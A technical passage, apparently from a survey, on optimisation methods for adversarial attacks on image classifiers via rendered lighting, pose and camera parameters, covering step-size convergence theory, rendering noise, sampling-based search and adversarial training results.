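Suppose the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. If the loss is concave and attains a maximum, the highest loss found then converges to that maximum, even if the loss has kinks. The first condition on the step sizes lets the attack travel any distance, and the second limits the total effect of overshooting. A step size of 0.1/k at step k meets both conditions, while 0.1/√k meets only the first.

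These conditions apply to attacks with unlimited steps. In 100 steps, a parameter can move at most 0.52 in total with a step size of 0.1/k, 1.86 with 0.1/√k and 10 with a fixed step size of 0.1. The 0.1/k schedule, which has the better guarantee, may therefore leave a short attack close to its starting point.

Auto-PGD, a pixel attack, adapts its step size to the number of iterations available and to the attack's progress. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared it with PGD at several fixed step sizes. PGD's loss and robust accuracy levelled off quickly, while Auto-PGD kept improving. The same method of adapting the step size applies directly to scene parameters.

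An attacker who wants one wrong answer can stop as soon as the label changes. To get closer to a peak, the attacker needs a test for whether the parameters have settled, and the obvious tests can mislead:

- A small gradient may only mean that the network is confident, so an attack with this test could stop before its first step.
- A large gradient may remain at a limit. In the example with the range from 0.1 to 0.4, the derivative at 0.1 is −0.1, but projection cancels the move. The length of a trial raw step after projection is a better measure, because it is zero there.
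- Fixed sign and normalised steps don't get shorter near a peak, so a test for small movements never succeeds while the attack bounces. The attacker can instead halve α whenever the best loss has not improved for several steps, and stop once α is small enough.

If the attack runs out of iterations while the loss is still rising, its result is only a lower bound on the highest loss.

### Guarantees for normalised steps

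Normalised steps can find the highest loss if the loss is quasi-concave, which is a weaker condition than concavity. A loss is quasi-concave if the scenes at or above any given loss form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. A quasi-concave loss can be almost flat in one place and very steep in another. In minimisation problems, the equivalent condition is called quasi-convexity.

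Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Beyond Convexity*, credit Nesterov (1984) with the first proof. For a differentiable quasi-concave loss, normalised steps come within η of the maximum in a number of steps of order 1/η². Hazan and colleagues showed that the slope needs a limit only near the peak. Let D be the distance from the starting scene to the peak, G the largest slope near the peak, and C the largest curvature there. The gradient must also be non-zero everywhere except at a maximum. Their two results are:

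- With a limited slope, α = η/G reaches accuracy η within G²D²/η² steps.
- With limited curvature, α = √(2η/C) reaches accuracy η within CD²/(2η) steps.

If D = 1 and G = C = 2, the first result gives 400 steps for an accuracy of 0.1 and 40,000 steps for 0.01, while the second gives 10 and 100.

The proof tracks the distance to the peak θ*, because the loss can fall along the way. Let u be the direction of the gradient at a scene whose loss is more than η below the maximum. Every point within η/G of the peak has a higher loss than this scene. Quasi-concavity then implies that u doesn't point away from any of them, including the point θ* − (η/G)u. The displacement from the scene to the peak therefore has a component of at least η/G along u. A step of length α along u changes the squared distance to the peak by at most −2α(η/G) + α², which equals −η²/G² when α = η/G. The squared distance starts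 at D² and can't become negative, so the attack must reach a loss within η of the maximum in at most G²D²/η² steps. The bound still holds if each step is projected onto a convex set containing the peak, since projection never moves a point further from the peak.

Quasi-concavity fails easily, even with a single peak. Suppose a and b describe the settings of two lamps, and the loss is the sum of two S-shaped curves:

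L = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ)

The settings (−2.77, 1.39) and (1.39, −2.77) both give a loss of 0.86, but the point halfway between them gives only 0.67. The function still satisfies a weaker condition from Hazan and colleagues. This condition requires that, at every scene whose loss is more than η below the maximum, the gradient is non-zero and does not point away from any scene in a small ball around the peak.

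Normalised steps also help at saddle points, where the gradient is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Murray, Swenson and Kar (2017), in *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied the continuous-time limit of very small steps. Raw and normalised motion follow the same path, but raw motion can take arbitrarily long to pass a saddle. Normalised motion always has speed 1 and leaves a small ball of radius r around the saddle within time 5√κ · r, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute curvature at the saddle. With κ = 100 and r = 0.1, this bound is 5, or about 500 steps of 0.01 if they follow the continuous path closely. The result requires a twice continuously differentiable loss and a saddle with non-zero curvature in every direction.

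Levy's *The Power of Normalization* (2016) explains how discrete steps produce the same effect. If the loss curves upwards with curvature 1 in some direction, a raw step multiplies the distance from the saddle in that direction by 1 + α, and a normalised step multiplies it by 1 + α/‖∇‖₂. With α = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.005, the factor is 1.01 for the raw step and 3 for the normalised step.

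### The last scene and the flattest peak

Hazan and colleagues return the best scene, but many programs return the last one. Takezawa and Gorbunov (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Normalized Gradient Descent Under Hölder Smoothness*, analysed the last scene for concave losses whose gradient obeys

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖₂ ≤ M‖θ − θ′‖₂^ν, with ν between 0 and 1

The gradient's rate of change is bounded when ν = 1, but only its size is bounded when ν = 0, so the objective can have kinks. With a constant step of D/√T, the best of T scenes is within order T^(−(1+ν)/2) of the maximum. The bound for the last scene is larger by a factor of (1 + ln T)^(1+ν), which at T = 100 is 5.6 for ν = 0 and 31 for ν = 1.

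An earlier lower bound shows that the logarithm is unavoidable for this step when ν = 0. For ν = 1, Takezawa and Gorbunov have numerical evidence that the last scene converges more slowly than 1/T, which raw steps achieve. A step that shrinks linearly removes the extra factor:

αₜ = (D/√T) · (1 − t/(T + 1))

The attacker doesn't know the distance D, but an attack that starts at the centre of a Euclidean ball of radius ε starts at most ε from the best permitted scene. If the permitted set is instead a box in which each of n parameters can change by up to ε, the limit is ε√n. Using these limits in place of D is only a heuristic, because the theorem uses the exact distance and doesn't include projection.

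When many scenes share the highest loss, normalised steps can favour some of them. Josz gives conditions under which slowly decaying steps lead to the flattest peaks. Applied to a scene, Josz's simplest example could describe a picture whose brightness is the product of a lamp's intensity a and the camera's exposure b:

L = −(ab − 1)²

Every point with ab = 1 is a peak. Very small unnormalised steps keep a² − b² nearly constant, so an attack that starts at (4, 0.1) ends near (4, 0.25). Normalised steps of size β/(k + 1)^(1/γ), with γ ≥ 2 and β small enough, almost surely converge to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). An error of 0.1 in the steepest direction lowers the loss by about 0.16 at (4, 0.25) but only 0.02 at (1, 1). A flat peak would therefore help someone who has to place a real lamp by hand.

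The drift comes from overshooting. Each normalised step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − α²/(a² + b²). (Josz's printed calculation makes the normalised gradient twice as long as it should be, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.) Near (4, 0.25), a step of 0.1 lowers a² − b² by only about 0.01 from a starting value of 16, so the drift is negligible in a ten-step attack. In this example, the sum of the squared step sizes must also be infinite, whereas the classical condition requires it to be finite. The location of the flattest peak also depends on the scale used to measure exposure.

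### Guarantees and counterexamples for sign steps

With exact derivatives, a sign step of fixed size need not converge even on the simplest concave loss, as the one-dimensional example shows. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent*, fix this by multiplying the step by the sum of the absolute derivatives:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α‖∇‖₁ · sign(∇)

Multiplying the sign step by ‖∇‖₁ makes it shrink near a peak. The shortfall in loss then provably falls by at least a constant factor at every step under two conditions. First, the gradient's rate of change must be bounded by a constant C∞, and the step size α must be below 2/C∞. Second, the loss must obey the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which says that ‖∇‖₁² is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall. The inequality rules out stationary points below the maximum but doesn't require concavity. In a test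 on x² + 3 sin²x, the ordinary sign step kept oscillating, with or without momentum, while the scaled step converged. A drawback for attacks is that the scaled step, like a raw gradient step, can become very small when the network is confident.

Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) compared the scaled sign step with the raw step in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*. On a smooth loss, the scaled sign step guarantees a gain proportional to ‖∇‖₁²/C∞, and the raw step guarantees one proportional to ‖∇‖₂²/C₂. C₂ is the largest curvature in any direction. C∞ measures how fast ‖∇‖₁ can change when every parameter moves by the same amount. It lies between C₂ and n · C₂ for n parameters.

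In the stop-sign example, the gradient was (0.02, −0.01), so ‖∇‖₁² is 0.0009 and ‖∇‖₂² is 0.0005. If the loss has curvature 1 along one parameter and 0.1 along the other, then C₂ = 1 and C∞ = 1.1, and the sign step's guaranteed gain is 1.64 times the raw step's. If the direction of highest curvature instead lies diagonally between the two parameters, C∞ rises to 2 and the ratio drops to 0.9.

In experiments on quadratic functions, Balles and colleagues found that sign steps did better when a few directions had much higher curvature than the rest and those directions roughly matched the coordinate axes. Lighting parameters may often violate the second condition. Two lamps that light the same surface both change its brightness, so the loss depends strongly on the sum of their intensities, which is a diagonal direction.

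Decaying the step doesn't always rescue the sign rule. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give a concave example, written here for maximisation:

L = −(0.5|a + b| + |a − b|)

The loss has its maximum of 0 at a = b = 0. At (1.2, 0.8), the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so the sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount. With α = 0.15, the attack moves to (1.05, 0.95), then to (0.9, 1.1), and then back to (1.05, 0.95). The sum a + b stays at 2, so the loss cannot rise above −1, whatever step sizes the attacker chooses. A raw gradient step lowers a by three times as much as it raises b, so the sum falls by α each time. The sign step's failure depends on the kink at a = b, and networks have many kinks.

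Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the trap by storing the difference between the intended raw step and the step taken, then adding it to the next step. The error in the neglected direction accumulates until it changes the sign of one of the step's components. For smooth losses, they prove that this method converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, apart from a term that shrinks faster.

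Bernstein and colleagues proved convergence to a stationary point with noisy derivatives for smooth losses that need not be concave. The loss must have an upper bound, its curvature must be bounded in every coordinate, and the derivative estimates must be correct on average with bounded variance. If the attack takes K steps and averages K estimates at each, it uses N = K² estimates in total, and the bound on the average of ‖∇‖₁ over the steps falls in proportion to N^(−1/4). An attack with 100 steps therefore needs 10,000 estimates, and halving the bound takes 160,000.

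*Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) reports that, under standard assumptions, sign steps with momentum converge at a rate of n · T^(−1/4), where n is the number of parameters and T is the number of steps. This bound is therefore over 300 times larger for 30,000 vertex coordinates than for the 93 lighting coefficients that affect a matt object.

### The step in PGD and an adaptive alternative

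PGD with sign steps adds projection, but the same objections apply. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, rewrite its step as a raw gradient step in which each coordinate has its own step size, α/|∇ᵢ|. This step size depends only on the current derivative and grows without limit as the derivative approaches zero. They conclude that PGD may fail to converge even on convex problems, citing counterexamples by Karimireddy and colleagues rather than giving a new proof.

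Their simplest alternative is AdaGrad, which divides by the accumulated size of all past derivatives:

θᵢ ← Π(θᵢ + α∇ᵢ/√Sᵢ)

Sᵢ is the sum of the squared derivatives for parameter i up to and including the current step. On the first step, AdaGrad moves exactly as far as a sign step. In the one-dimensional example, it goes from 0.25 to 0.15, 0.099, 0.067 and 0.045, and then covers about 31% of the remaining distance at each step, without bouncing.

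Their main method, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum. They proved that it converges if the loss is concave and both the gradients and the permitted set are bounded. The guarantee applies to the average of all the scenes visited. When the loss is concave, the loss at this average scene is at least as high as the average loss of the scenes visited. But a real attack may find one adversarial lamp position on the left and another on the right, and their average is a harmless position in the middle.

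Tao and colleagues justify concavity by noting that the permitted set is small, but a small set doesn't guarantee it. The cross-entropy of a linear network with two labels curves upwards everywhere, however small the set. Their experiments suggest that convergence matters little for the first goal. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten steps of PGD fooled a ResNet-34 network 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for AdaGrad. AdaMI and the sign-based momentum attack it modifies both reached 100%.

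### Rendering noise can reverse a sign

Suppose a few of a renderer's random light paths hit the edge of a shadow and return a large positive derivative, while most miss it and return a small negative one. A single estimate might be +3 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7. The averages are:

- derivative: 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2
- sign of the derivative: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

The attacker should increase the parameter, but the sign step usually lowers it. With α = 0.1, the sign step changes the parameter by −0.04 on average, which lowers the loss by about 0.008 per step. A raw gradient step changes it by +0.02 on average and raises the loss by 0.004. Karimireddy and colleagues use a similar example, in which the gradient is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, to show that sign steps of fixed size can move away from the optimum even on a linear function.

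The attacker can avoid this by averaging the estimates before taking the sign:

| Estimates averaged | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Taking a majority vote of the estimates' signs makes the problem worse. About 70 out of 100 estimates are negative, so the majority will almost certainly have the wrong sign. Bernstein and colleagues use such a vote to combine gradients from several machines, but their analysis assumes noise with a single, symmetric peak. Voting helps under that assumption because each estimate is more likely to have the correct sign than the wrong one.

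Bernstein and colleagues show that, for noise of any shape, the chance of a wrong sign is at most σ/|∇ᵢ|, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate. In the example, σ is 1.83 for one estimate and 1.83/√n for the average of n. The bound requires about 8,400 estimates to guarantee that the chance of a wrong sign is below 10%, though the table shows that 400 are more than enough here.

Momentum helps if it adds up the raw derivatives. With μ = 0.9, it is about as informative as an average of 19 estimates, which has the correct sign about two times in three. But MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that Tao and colleagues modify, divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it. With a single parameter, this turns every estimate into +1 or −1, so the running total ends up negative. Adam's average step in the example settles at about +0.11α, so it moves slowly in the right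 direction.

Normalised steps have the same weakness, because dividing by the length of a noisy gradient shrinks the rare large estimates most. Hazan and colleagues proved that their method can fail if it averages too few samples. In one version of their example, for an accuracy of 0.1, each sample's derivative is +0.95 with probability 0.1 and −0.05 otherwise, so the mean is +0.05. With two samples per step, the average has the wrong sign 81% of the time, and an attack that starts 3 units from the peak has less than a 1 in 260,000 chance of ever coming within 0.1 of the highest loss. Seven samples per step would make the correct sign slightly more likely than the wrong one.

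In general, they showed that 0.2/η samples per step can be too few, while on the order of 1/η² is enough under their assumptions. They did not determine whether a number in between would be enough. If the loss never exceeds 5 and the attack takes 400 steps with η = 0.1, then by their formula about 13,000 samples per step are enough to limit one of the two sources of failure to 5%. Raw steps can converge on concave losses with one sample per step if the steps shrink over time.

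These theorems assume that the gradient estimates are correct on average, but the network can break this assumption even if the renderer satisfies it. Suppose the noise-free value of a pixel is 0.5, and the loss has slope 0 when the pixel is below 0.55 and slope 1 above it. The correct slope is 0. If rendering noise makes the pixel 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average slope is 0.5, and averaging more gradients does not correct the error. Averaging many renders before passing the result to the network does, because the averaged pixel is close to 0.5. An attacker who wants the gradient for a noise-free picture should therefore use the samples to make one good render rather than to compute gradients from many noisy ones.

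### Where a renderer and a network leave the theorems

A scene attack reaches the strongest goal, the highest possible loss, when the attacker changes only the brightness of fixed lamps, the rendering program doesn't clip bright pixels, and a linear classifier chooses between two labels. The image and the classifier's score are then linear in the brightnesses, so the loss always rises in the same direction and each derivative keeps its sign. Sign steps move every lamp to the end of its range that gives the highest loss, and stop there. The loss is also quasi-concave, so the theorem for normalised steps applies.

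Replacing the linear classifier with a deep network removes quasi-concavity, since a bright light and a dim one may each fool the network while the light halfway between them doesn't. If the network uses only smooth functions and the derivatives are exact, raw or scaled sign steps still approach a stationary point as long as no lamp reaches a limit. But most image classifiers contain rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. The gradient jumps at the kink, so no finite C₂ or C∞ exists.

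Moving a lamp or an object shifts shadow edges and outlines, where the renderer may return a biased derivative or none. The objective can also have several separate peaks as the lamp's angles vary.

| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised steps, Hazan and colleagues | Quasi-concave, limited slope or curvature near the peak | Best scene close to the highest loss |
| Normalised steps, Takezawa and Gorbunov | Concave, no projection | Last scene close to the highest loss |
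| Normalised motion, Murray and colleagues | Twice differentiable, continuous time | Quick escape from a saddle |
| Sign steps, Bernstein and colleagues | Smooth, unbiased noise, large batches, no projection | Small gradient on average |
| AdaMI, Tao and colleagues | Concave, bounded gradients | Average scene close to the highest loss |

None of these results covers an attack that moves a lamp to fool a standard deep network. Josz's theorem allows the objective to have kinks and many peaks, but it requires a second function that decreases along the optimisation path in a specific way. Josz constructs such functions only for short formulas.

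With very few parameters, the attacker can check the result with a grid search instead of a theorem. In the stop-sign example, each of two angles may change by up to 20° in either direction, so a grid with a spacing of 1° contains 41 × 41 = 1,681 scenes. At two seconds per render, this takes 56 minutes. The highest loss on the grid is close to the highest loss in the permitted set unless the loss changes sharply between neighbouring scenes. This check is impractical for 93 lighting coefficients, because a grid with 41 values for each would contain 41⁹³ scenes.

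## Discontinuous losses, restarts and evolutionary search

The derivatives of the image with respect to a lamp's brightness stay the same as the brightness changes, at least until pixels clip, but the derivatives with respect to the rotation of an object or the camera can become useless within a degree. Suppose a stop sign is 200 pixels across and turns by 1° in the plane of the image. Points on its rim move by about 1.7 pixels, so pixels just inside the border can change from red to the colour of the sky, all along the border at the same time. If the sign can turn by 30° either way, the range contains 60 steps of 1°, and the loss can rise and fall many times across it.

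Turning an object out of the picture plane also uncovers the background behind it, which Venkatesh and colleagues give as the main reason the loss is discontinuous. At 60° away from the camera, the same sign looks 100 pixels wide, and one more degree narrows it by 3 pixels. In a renderer that shoots a few rays per pixel, the loss jumps whenever an edge crosses a ray.

Gradient ascent tends to stop too early when the loss has several peaks or flat regions. Suppose the loss has a peak of 0.4 at 3° and another of 2.5 at 20°, with a valley between them. An attack that starts at 0° climbs to 3° and stays there unless a step is long enough to cross the valley. If the loss is instead flat at 0.1 up to 20° and then jumps to 2.5, the derivative at the start is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

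The simplest remedy is random search, which renders scenes drawn at random from the permitted set and keeps the one with the highest loss. If the network is wrong on 10% of the permitted scenes, ten tries find a failure 65% of the time. If it is wrong on only 1%, ten tries find one 10% of the time and 225 tries find one 90% of the time. An attacker can also restart gradient ascent from many random scenes. This can succeed even if none of the starting scenes is a failure, as long as one lies on a slope that leads up to a failure.

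### Rotated and shifted photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested gradient ascent and grid search on a problem with only three parameters. They rotated flat images by up to 30° and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of their size. The program interpolates between pixels when it moves an image, so the loss is differentiable with respect to the angle and the two shifts. The gradient attack took 200 steps from a random start, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts.

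| Attack | Accuracy, MNIST digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did about as well as a single random transformation. It starts from a random transformation, so its 200 steps improved the attack very little. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many low peaks. The digit images had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is of little use. The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifier were often scattered across the range, with correctly classified angles between them.

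*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search over rotations and shifts finds more failures than gradient attacks do. It also reports that a grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a grid of 775. Researchers can therefore measure how far an attack falls short of the worst case when there are three parameters, but this is much harder with a full scene.

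*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) reports the same weakness in an aircraft landing system. A network locates the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The attack rolls the camera by up to 30° and, in a second version, also changes the contrast. Auto-PGD, the pixel attack with an adaptive step size, often did worse than random sampling here.

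The standard solver has no derivatives, so Theau and Ducoffe used a differentiable replacement for the gradient attack. They attribute the attack's failure to the shape of the loss and argue that the replacement was accurate enough, with a median position error of 238 m against 201 m for the standard solver. However, some extreme cases raised the replacement's mean error to 58.6% of the true distance. An attack searches for extreme cases, so the replacement may have contributed to the failure.

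Their alternative is DIRECT, a derivative-free search. It divides the permitted set into boxes and measures the loss at the centre of each. If the loss can change by at most K per unit of distance, a box with loss c at its centre and corners at distance d cannot contain a loss above c + Kd. The true K is unknown, so DIRECT subdivides every box that has the highest bound for some value of K. This favours boxes that are large or have a high loss at the centre.

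After ten iterations, the boxes due for subdivision covered less than 20% of the search space. The worst case could still lie outside these boxes, although Theau and Ducoffe state that it must be inside them. When DIRECT first cuts a range into three equal parts, only the part with the highest loss at its centre qualifies for further subdivision, and a narrow peak could be in either of the others. DIRECT keeps those parts and can return to them later, so it still converges eventually if K is finite.

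### Objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, moved from flat images to 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck. They varied each object's position and rotation, with three parameters for each, and allowed every rotation and any position that kept the object's centre in view. For the median object, the Inception-v3 classifier was right on only 3.09% of random poses, so an untargeted attack with such loose limits hardly needs optimisation. The classifier was also sensitive to small changes from poses it recognised. When they varied one angle at a time, the smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8° and 10°.

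Alcorn and colleagues compared search methods on the harder task of producing a chosen wrong label. They picked 50 target labels for each object and ran 50 trials per label with each method. Each trial started from a pose found by sampling 300 random poses, then ran for 100 iterations.

| Search method | Median share of trials that hit the target | Median probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
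| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradients from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer was the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which only approximates derivatives near edges. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. They also warn that its result is not directly comparable with the others because they could not match the lighting and surface detail exactly. The result is therefore weak evidence against accurate renderer gradients.

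Alcorn and colleagues compared central differences and random search over equal numbers of iterations but very unequal numbers of renders. They stored each angle as a cosine and a sine to avoid a break between 0° and 360°, which gave nine parameters in total. Central differences therefore need 18 renders per step, or 1,800 in 100 steps, while random search used 100.

Random search might have caught up if given the same number of renders. If 400 random poses (the first 300 plus 100 more) hit a target 78% of the time, each pose has about a 0.4% chance. At that rate, 2,100 poses would hit it more than 99.9% of the time. This estimate is rough because the search narrows its range after the first 300 poses. The targets also favour random search, because they were the wrong labels it had produced most often. Finite differences may still be better at raising the target's probability once a search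 has found a promising pose.

### Alternating sampling and gradient steps

Venkatesh and colleagues start from the idea that a gradient can be useful locally even if it doesn't lead to the highest loss. Their method, Alternating Evolutionary Sampling and Descent (ASD), uses random samples to explore the permitted set and gradients to improve each sample. The sampling comes from covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), an evolutionary search that draws candidates from a normal distribution and reshapes it around the best ones. Each round has five parts:

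1. Draw several scene changes δᵢ from a normal distribution with centre z and covariance matrix C.
2. Improve each one with a few projected gradient steps.
3. Compute the losses and keep only the samples with the highest.
4. Update the distribution using the samples that remain.
5. Record the best scene found so far.

In simplified form, the update is:

z′ = z + α Σ wᵢ(δᵢ − z)

C′ = Σ wᵢ(δᵢ − z)(δᵢ − z)ᵀ

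- wᵢ is the loss of sample i divided by the total loss of the samples kept.
- α sets how far the centre moves.
- C describes how widely the samples spread in each direction, and which parameters tend to change together.

Suppose the attacker varies two camera angles, the centre is at (0°, 0°), and the three best samples are (4°, 2°), (6°, 4°) and (−1°, 1°), with losses of 1, 2 and 1. The weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With α = 1, the centre moves to (3.75°, 2.75°). The new spread is 4.7° in the first angle and 3.0° in the second, with a correlation of 0.96, so most of the next samples will lie along a diagonal on which both angles rise or fall together. This pattern cannot be found from the gradient at one scene, which depends only on the loss in the immediate surroundings.

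With fewer samples than parameters, this simplified update leaves some directions unsearched. In a search over 17 parameters, for example, seven samples can spread in at most seven directions. Full versions of CMA blend each new covariance matrix with the old one, so the search can still explore the other directions.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the method on 3D models of 56 traffic signs, with a classifier that was 95% accurate on unaltered scenes. The smaller problem had seven parameters for the camera's pose and the light's position. The larger one added ten for the light's colours and the sign's shininess. Each parameter could change by up to 20% of its total range. They gave all four attacks a budget of about 225 evaluations per scene:

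| Attack | Use of the budget | Robust accuracy, 7 parameters | Robust accuracy, 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 scenes | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| CMA alone | 25 rounds of 9 scenes | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Random starts with gradients | 45 starts, 4 steps each | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| ASD | 8 rounds of 7 scenes, 3 steps each | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Adding gradients to random search lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 with seven parameters and by 0.15 with 17. CMA's advantage over random search stayed about the same, at 0.07 and 0.06. Gradients therefore helped more with 17 parameters, though the number of parameters may not be the only reason. None of the ten added parameters moves an outline, so the loss probably changes more smoothly with them than with the camera's pose.

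Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Venkatesh and colleagues held out one scene configuration per sign for testing, which makes 56 scenes if they tested each once. In that case, a single scene changes a result by 0.018, about the difference between CMA alone and random starts with gradients in the smaller problem.

The budget also counts a gradient step as one evaluation, although each step needs a backward pass through the network and renderer as well as a forward pass. The random starts needed 180 gradients. At Redner's ratio of 10 to 20 renders per gradient, these would take the same time as 1,800 to 3,600 renders. The ratio may be much lower in PyTorch3D, which Venkatesh and colleagues used, but comparing running times would still favour the gradient-free attacks more than comparing evaluations does.

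With seven parameters, a grid search was also feasible. Trying four values per parameter took 16,384 evaluations and lowered robust accuracy to 0.35. Trying three values per parameter, then taking six gradient steps from each of the 2,187 resulting scenes, took 15,309 evaluations and lowered it to 0.27. Gradient steps were therefore a better use of evaluations than a finer grid. Attacks that use fewer evaluations miss many of these failures, since ASD left robust accuracy at 0.46. With 17 parameters, however, the three-value grid with gradient steps would need about 900 million evaluations.

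### Training against each attack

Venkatesh and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the ordinary classifier on the scenes each attack produced. They tested the seven-parameter classifiers with the grid and gradient steps, and the 17-parameter ones with two attacks of about 50,000 evaluations each. The table gives robust accuracy, so higher numbers mean a better defence.

| Training scenes | 7 parameters, grid with gradients | 17 parameters, ASD | 17 parameters, random starts with gradients |
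|---|---|---|---|
| New random scenes | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Random search | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| CMA alone | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Random starts with gradients | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| ASD | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Accuracy on unaltered scenes stayed at about 93%. An unlimited supply of new random scenes helped much less than the worst of 225. Two existing defences, TRADES and local linearisation, reached only 0.28 and 0.30 with seven parameters, compared with 0.27 for the undefended classifier.

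A stronger attack did not always produce a better classifier. With seven parameters, CMA alone was a slightly weaker attack than gradients with random starts, but training against it gave higher robust accuracy (0.89 versus 0.80) and matched ASD. With 17 parameters, CMA fell well behind the two methods that use gradients.

The evidence that ASD is the best training method for 17 parameters is mixed. The ASD-trained classifier leads by 0.08 when the test attack is also ASD, but this test may favour it because it trained against the same attack. When the test attack uses random starts with gradients, it ties at 0.73 with the classifier trained against that attack, even though this test should favour the latter.

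The test signs also appeared in training, in other configurations. Alcorn and colleagues found that such overlap can lead to much lower test error. After they trained AlexNet on random poses of their 30 objects, its error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but was still 89.2% on seven unseen objects.

### Searching for a distribution of viewpoints

CMA reshapes a distribution to find one scene, whereas ViewFool, a 2022 attack, searches for a distribution of viewpoints that mislead a classifier. According to *RenderBender*, ViewFool used radiance fields of 3D objects, with 100 images per object, and found the vision transformer ViT-B/16 more robust than ResNet-50.

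Averaging over viewpoints also makes a discontinuous loss smooth. Suppose the loss is 0.1 when the camera angle is below 10° and 2.1 above it. A gradient attack at 7° gets a derivative of zero. If the attacker draws angles from a normal distribution centred on 7° with a standard deviation of 3°, about 16% of them exceed 10°, and the average loss is 0.42. The derivative of this average with respect to the centre is 0.16 per degree, so the attacker now has a gradient to follow.

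The attacker can estimate that slope without differentiating the renderer:

slope = average of L(θ) · (θ − z)/s²

Here z is the centre of the distribution and s is its standard deviation. Each update moves the centre towards samples with a high loss. The attacker also learns whether neighbouring viewpoints fool the network, which matters because nobody can place a real camera exactly. However, the estimate is noisy and needs more samples as the number of parameters grows.

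### Five samples against five gradient steps

Sampling also did well in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, where it was a baseline for the three gradient attacks. Jain and colleagues drew five poses per image, either at random or from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over a range. If any pose fooled the network, they kept the one that produced the highest confidence in a wrong label.

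| Attack | Accuracy, VGG-16 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Halton, up to 0.75 radians | 0.274 | 0.383 |
| Random, up to 0.75 radians | 0.582 | 0.520 |
| Halton, up to 0.3 radians | 0.757 | 0.793 |
| Random, up to 0.3 radians | 0.830 | 0.749 |
| Best gradient attack | 0.485 | 0.468 |

Halton sampling over the wide range beat every gradient attack on both networks. Sampling took five trials to get one useful image, which Jain and colleagues consider inefficient, but their gradient attacks also ran for five iterations, and each iteration needed derivatives as well as a render. The gradient attacks on VGG-16 could turn an object at least as far as sampling could, so the sampling range was not unusually wide. The gradient attacks could also move vertices, while sampling changed only the pose.

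A possible explanation is that sampling can reach a pose far from the start in a single try, while a gradient attack has to keep moving in one direction to get that far. For cars, the Halton images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.55 from the originals, compared with 0.46 for Carlini-Wagner, the strongest gradient attack on VGG-16. Accuracy on cars was 0.017 with Halton sampling and 0.353 with Carlini-Wagner. The large gap between Halton and random sampling is harder to explain. Random sampling was stronger over the narrow range on ResNet-50, so even spacing is not always an advantage. With only five points per image, a few lucky poses could account for much of the gap.

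### When gradients earn their cost

These experiments changed few parameters, and most of those parameters moved outlines. Lighting coefficients and vertex positions are more numerous, which makes random search much harder. Liu and colleagues compared adversarial and random changes within the same parametric norm balls, and the adversarial changes fooled the classifier more often for both lighting and shape.

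The advantage grows with the number of parameters even if the loss is perfectly smooth. Suppose the loss is linear within the permitted box and all n parameters have derivatives of the same size. The best corner of the box raises the loss by n units. A random point in the box changes it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of √(n/3), because most of the changes cancel. The best of 225 random points is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, or slightly less when n is small:

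| Parameters | Best of 225 random points, as a share of the largest possible rise |
|---|---|
| 7 | About 60% |
| 17 | 38% |
| 93 lighting coefficients | 17% |
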